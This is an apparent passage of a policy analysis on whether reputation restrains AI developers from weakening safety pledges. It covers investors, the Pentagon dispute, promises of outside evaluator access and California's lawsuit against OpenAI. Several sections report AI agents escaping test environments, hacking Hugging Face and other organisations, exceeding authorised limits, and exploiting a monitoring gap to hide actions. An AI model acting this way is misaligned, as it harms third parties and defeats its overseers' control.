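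Customers can switch AI developers fairly easily, and no company has led the market for long. But a customer who left Anthropic over safety would have had to choose a company that experts graded lower, because Anthropic still had the best grade in the AI Safety Index, a C+. Price seems to have mattered more to customers than pledges did. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, models that anyone can download handled more than half of all text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April.

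### Investors

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, shortly before it changed its policy. Its valuation reached $2 trillion by mid-August, then fell to about $1.5 trillion by late October, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. The fall may not have been a penalty for the policy change, because it came at least six months later, while growth was slowing and prices were dropping. OpenAI had cut its prices to a fifth of their previous level in July, and Anthropic had cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20 per cent in September.

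Investors may even prefer a company to promise less. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its safety measures may let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also warns that managing safety risks poorly could damage its brand. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the listed risks include the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. These warnings are weak evidence that the company fears for its reputation, because companies routinely list every risk they can think of before selling shares.

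Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's filing contains little about the risks to people other than investors. That is to be expected in a document for people deciding whether to buy shares, and it shows how little investors need to care about harm to third parties.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also notes that a special class of shares will let the founders run the company more or less indefinitely. Unlike Brewster's governments, the founders should therefore still be in charge when any damage to the company's reputation arrives, but shareholders who objected to a broken pledge could not easily remove them.

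Once Anthropic's shares trade on a stock exchange, researchers will be able to use event studies on its later decisions. They will have to wait longer for OpenAI, which plans to delay its listing until 2027.

### Staff and the public

Employees can often see a breach that nobody outside the company can. When the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team left in 2024, the company lost two well-known researchers, and their departure drew public attention to its broken or delayed promise of computing power. OpenAI has since fired three employees who worked on safety, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Afterwards they said they feared the company was retreating from a promise to admit outside evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two groups investigating a cyberattack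 by the company's models. These facts do not show why OpenAI dismissed them, but the firings may make other employees more hesitant to raise concerns.

Members of the public can cancel a subscription, but they influence a developer mostly through governments, which can harm it much more.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government has punished Anthropic, an AI developer, for keeping a commitment. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon demanded permission to use the company's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic did not allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios notes that several AI companies that once broadly prohibited military work have since moved towards it.

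Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, two days after it dropped its promise to pause. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

The contract was worth little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year, but losing other government work and contractors could have cost it far more. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restrictions because it believed the company would keep them, so none of this was a reputational penalty.

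Anthropic gained some goodwill. That weekend its Claude app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Guzman would expect such a costly refusal to improve Anthropic's reputation if observers had thought the company would give in. But the new users may have joined because they cared about surveillance or disliked the administration, and many may never have heard of the promise to pause.

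Anthropic made both decisions in the same week, which makes it hard to describe the company as simply reliable or unreliable. Its leaders still believed in the restrictions on military use but no longer believed that Anthropic should pause development on its own. The restrictions also faced an immediate and very public test. The promise to pause might have required Anthropic to stop developing its main product, though nobody outside the company could say when.

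### What the companies did after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

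OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training and moving resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its own framework. The framework may therefore have influenced the decision, even though OpenAI had already weakened it. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

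OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. It used agents to look for ways out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

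Outsiders could confirm only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs.

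### New promises and what came of them

On 12 September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. This access would let evaluators watch a model during training and talk to the people building it, rather than test only what the company gave them.

Anthropic went further towards keeping the promise, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can remove narrowly defined secrets from METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and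 METR can publicly challenge the removals.

Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic had recently become more flexible. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

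Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any serious conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

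OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the announcement linked the evaluators to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies had signed on 29 September. The accord calls for independent assessment but not employee-like access. OpenAI could present its agreements with the evaluators as a promise kept by measuring itself against the accord. This is close to dilution, except that OpenAI stopped referring to the stronger promise instead of amending it.

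The accord is one page long. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates.

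| Promise | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic: employee-like access for evaluators | METR had it, with some exclusions. Other evaluators had less. |
| OpenAI: the same | Four evaluators had narrower access. |
| Accord: an internal team and an external auditor | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Accord: minimum standards for internal controls | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| Accord: review by a board committee | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027. |

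The dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. But if a company promises only to aim for a meeting and the meeting never happens, it has not clearly broken its word.

### How the three views fare

The companies' actions after the incidents give some support to Guzman's view. They gave up training time and let outsiders examine their work, which is more than an apology. They also concentrated on steps others could see, as one would expect of organisations trying to regain trust.

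However, the companies made these efforts after their models had attacked outsiders, not after weakening their pledges. OpenAI's changes to its framework in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026 brought criticism and poor grades, but no clear loss of business and, as far as is publicly known, no investigation. This fits Downs and Jones's view that reputation restrains organisations weakly and unevenly. It also suggests that these audiences care more about visible harm than about whether a company keeps its word.

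The evidence that OpenAI is concerned mainly with appearances is mixed. Altman's promise got wide attention in September, and the agreements two months later offered much less than he had promised. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and it published independent reports on the Hugging Face attack as well as its own technical account. Daugirdas found a similar move towards openness at the UN after its sexual abuse scandal.

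OpenAI had a more damaged reputation than Anthropic and delivered less of the same promise, but two companies are too few to show why. A distrusted company may try less hard. OpenAI also faces more lawsuits, which give it good reason to stop outsiders from publishing what its staff tell them. Anthropic also had a closer relationship with METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

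### Other reasons for the same conduct

The companies may have been frightened of their own models. An agent that can escape from a test and hide what it is doing threatens its developer as well as everyone else, so OpenAI would have had reason to pause even if nobody had heard about the attack. OpenAI began its September pause before telling the public about that month's incident, which fits this explanation. But the earlier attack was already notorious, and OpenAI must have expected another one to become public.

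Anthropic also had shares to sell, and it announced METR's access 11 days before it published its prospectus. Having an independent evaluator in place would have reassured investors. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The size of that investment suggests that the aim is not only to look good, though the expectation isn't binding and Accenture may hope to sell the service to other developers.

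Investigations are another explanation. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, is examining several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November, the day the company announced its evaluators. OpenAI must have negotiated its agreements with the evaluators before the lawsuit, but it already knew about the investigation.

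### When a voluntary promise becomes evidence

California is suing OpenAI partly over its public assurances about safety, which Attorney General Bonta calls deceptive. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He says OpenAI told the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents were escaping. CBS News reports his claim that the Hugging Face hack was one of 80 known incidents (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified. No court has yet ruled.

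In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta is asking the court to change how the company works and take away any profits from the practices he objects to. If he wins, a company could lose far more over a misleading promise than it has ever lost through its customers' reactions. California sued even though it would lose a lot if AI companies left. They attracted $366 billion in venture capital to the state in 2026, according to a report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

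When Marc Kasky sued Nike, the company responded by holding back a report on its conduct. An AI company that fears a similar lawsuit can make its models safer, but it can also say less about them. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

California's SB 53 partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework and allowing penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fine alone would hardly deter such a company. An official finding that the company had broken its own rules might matter more, because it would establish the facts and give customers, investors and other regulators a clear basis for acting. But a company can avoid such a finding by openly lowering its standards before it would break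 them.

### Whether reputation can deter an AI developer

Hugging Face noticed the break-in and disclosed it, but when a company skips a safety test or quietly gives its safety team too little computing power, there is no victim to complain. Detection then depends on employees and evaluators, so the limits on what OpenAI's evaluators can publish matter a good deal. Evaluators may also find a problem without being able to make the company fix it. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says evaluations need to be backed by other tools, including a requirement that companies correct the problems evaluators find.

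Competition raises the cost of keeping a promise that delays a new model. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. On the figures above, that is over $13 billion, and Anthropic could lose much of this business if rivals released better models while it waited.

Suppose that keeping a safety promise costs a company 10 if its rivals also wait, but 60 if they do not, because customers leave for the newer models. Breaking the promise would cost it 40 in lost trust if its rivals had kept theirs, but only 10 if they had all broken them, because no competitor would look more trustworthy. If $r$ is the chance that its rivals keep their promises, the company keeps its own when

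$$10r + 60(1-r) < 40r + 10(1-r)$$

This requires $r$ to be above about 63 per cent. If a company always lost 40 by breaking the promise, a chance of just over 40 per cent would be enough. So each company that weakens its promise gives the others two reasons to weaken theirs. They lose more by waiting, and they would lose less trust than before if they stopped waiting.

OpenAI's pauses show that a single company can slow down, at least briefly, although Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that none can without help from regulators. But the research institute Epoch AI estimates that freely available models are only about four months behind the best private ones. An 11-day pause uses up roughly a tenth of that lead, and a four-month pause could use up all of it.

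If a law applied to every developer, each would lose less to its rivals by waiting. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require all leading developers to admit outside evaluators. A company might support such a law because it wants to be careful but fears its rivals will not be, or because it is large and can afford evaluators more easily than its smaller competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them from competition.
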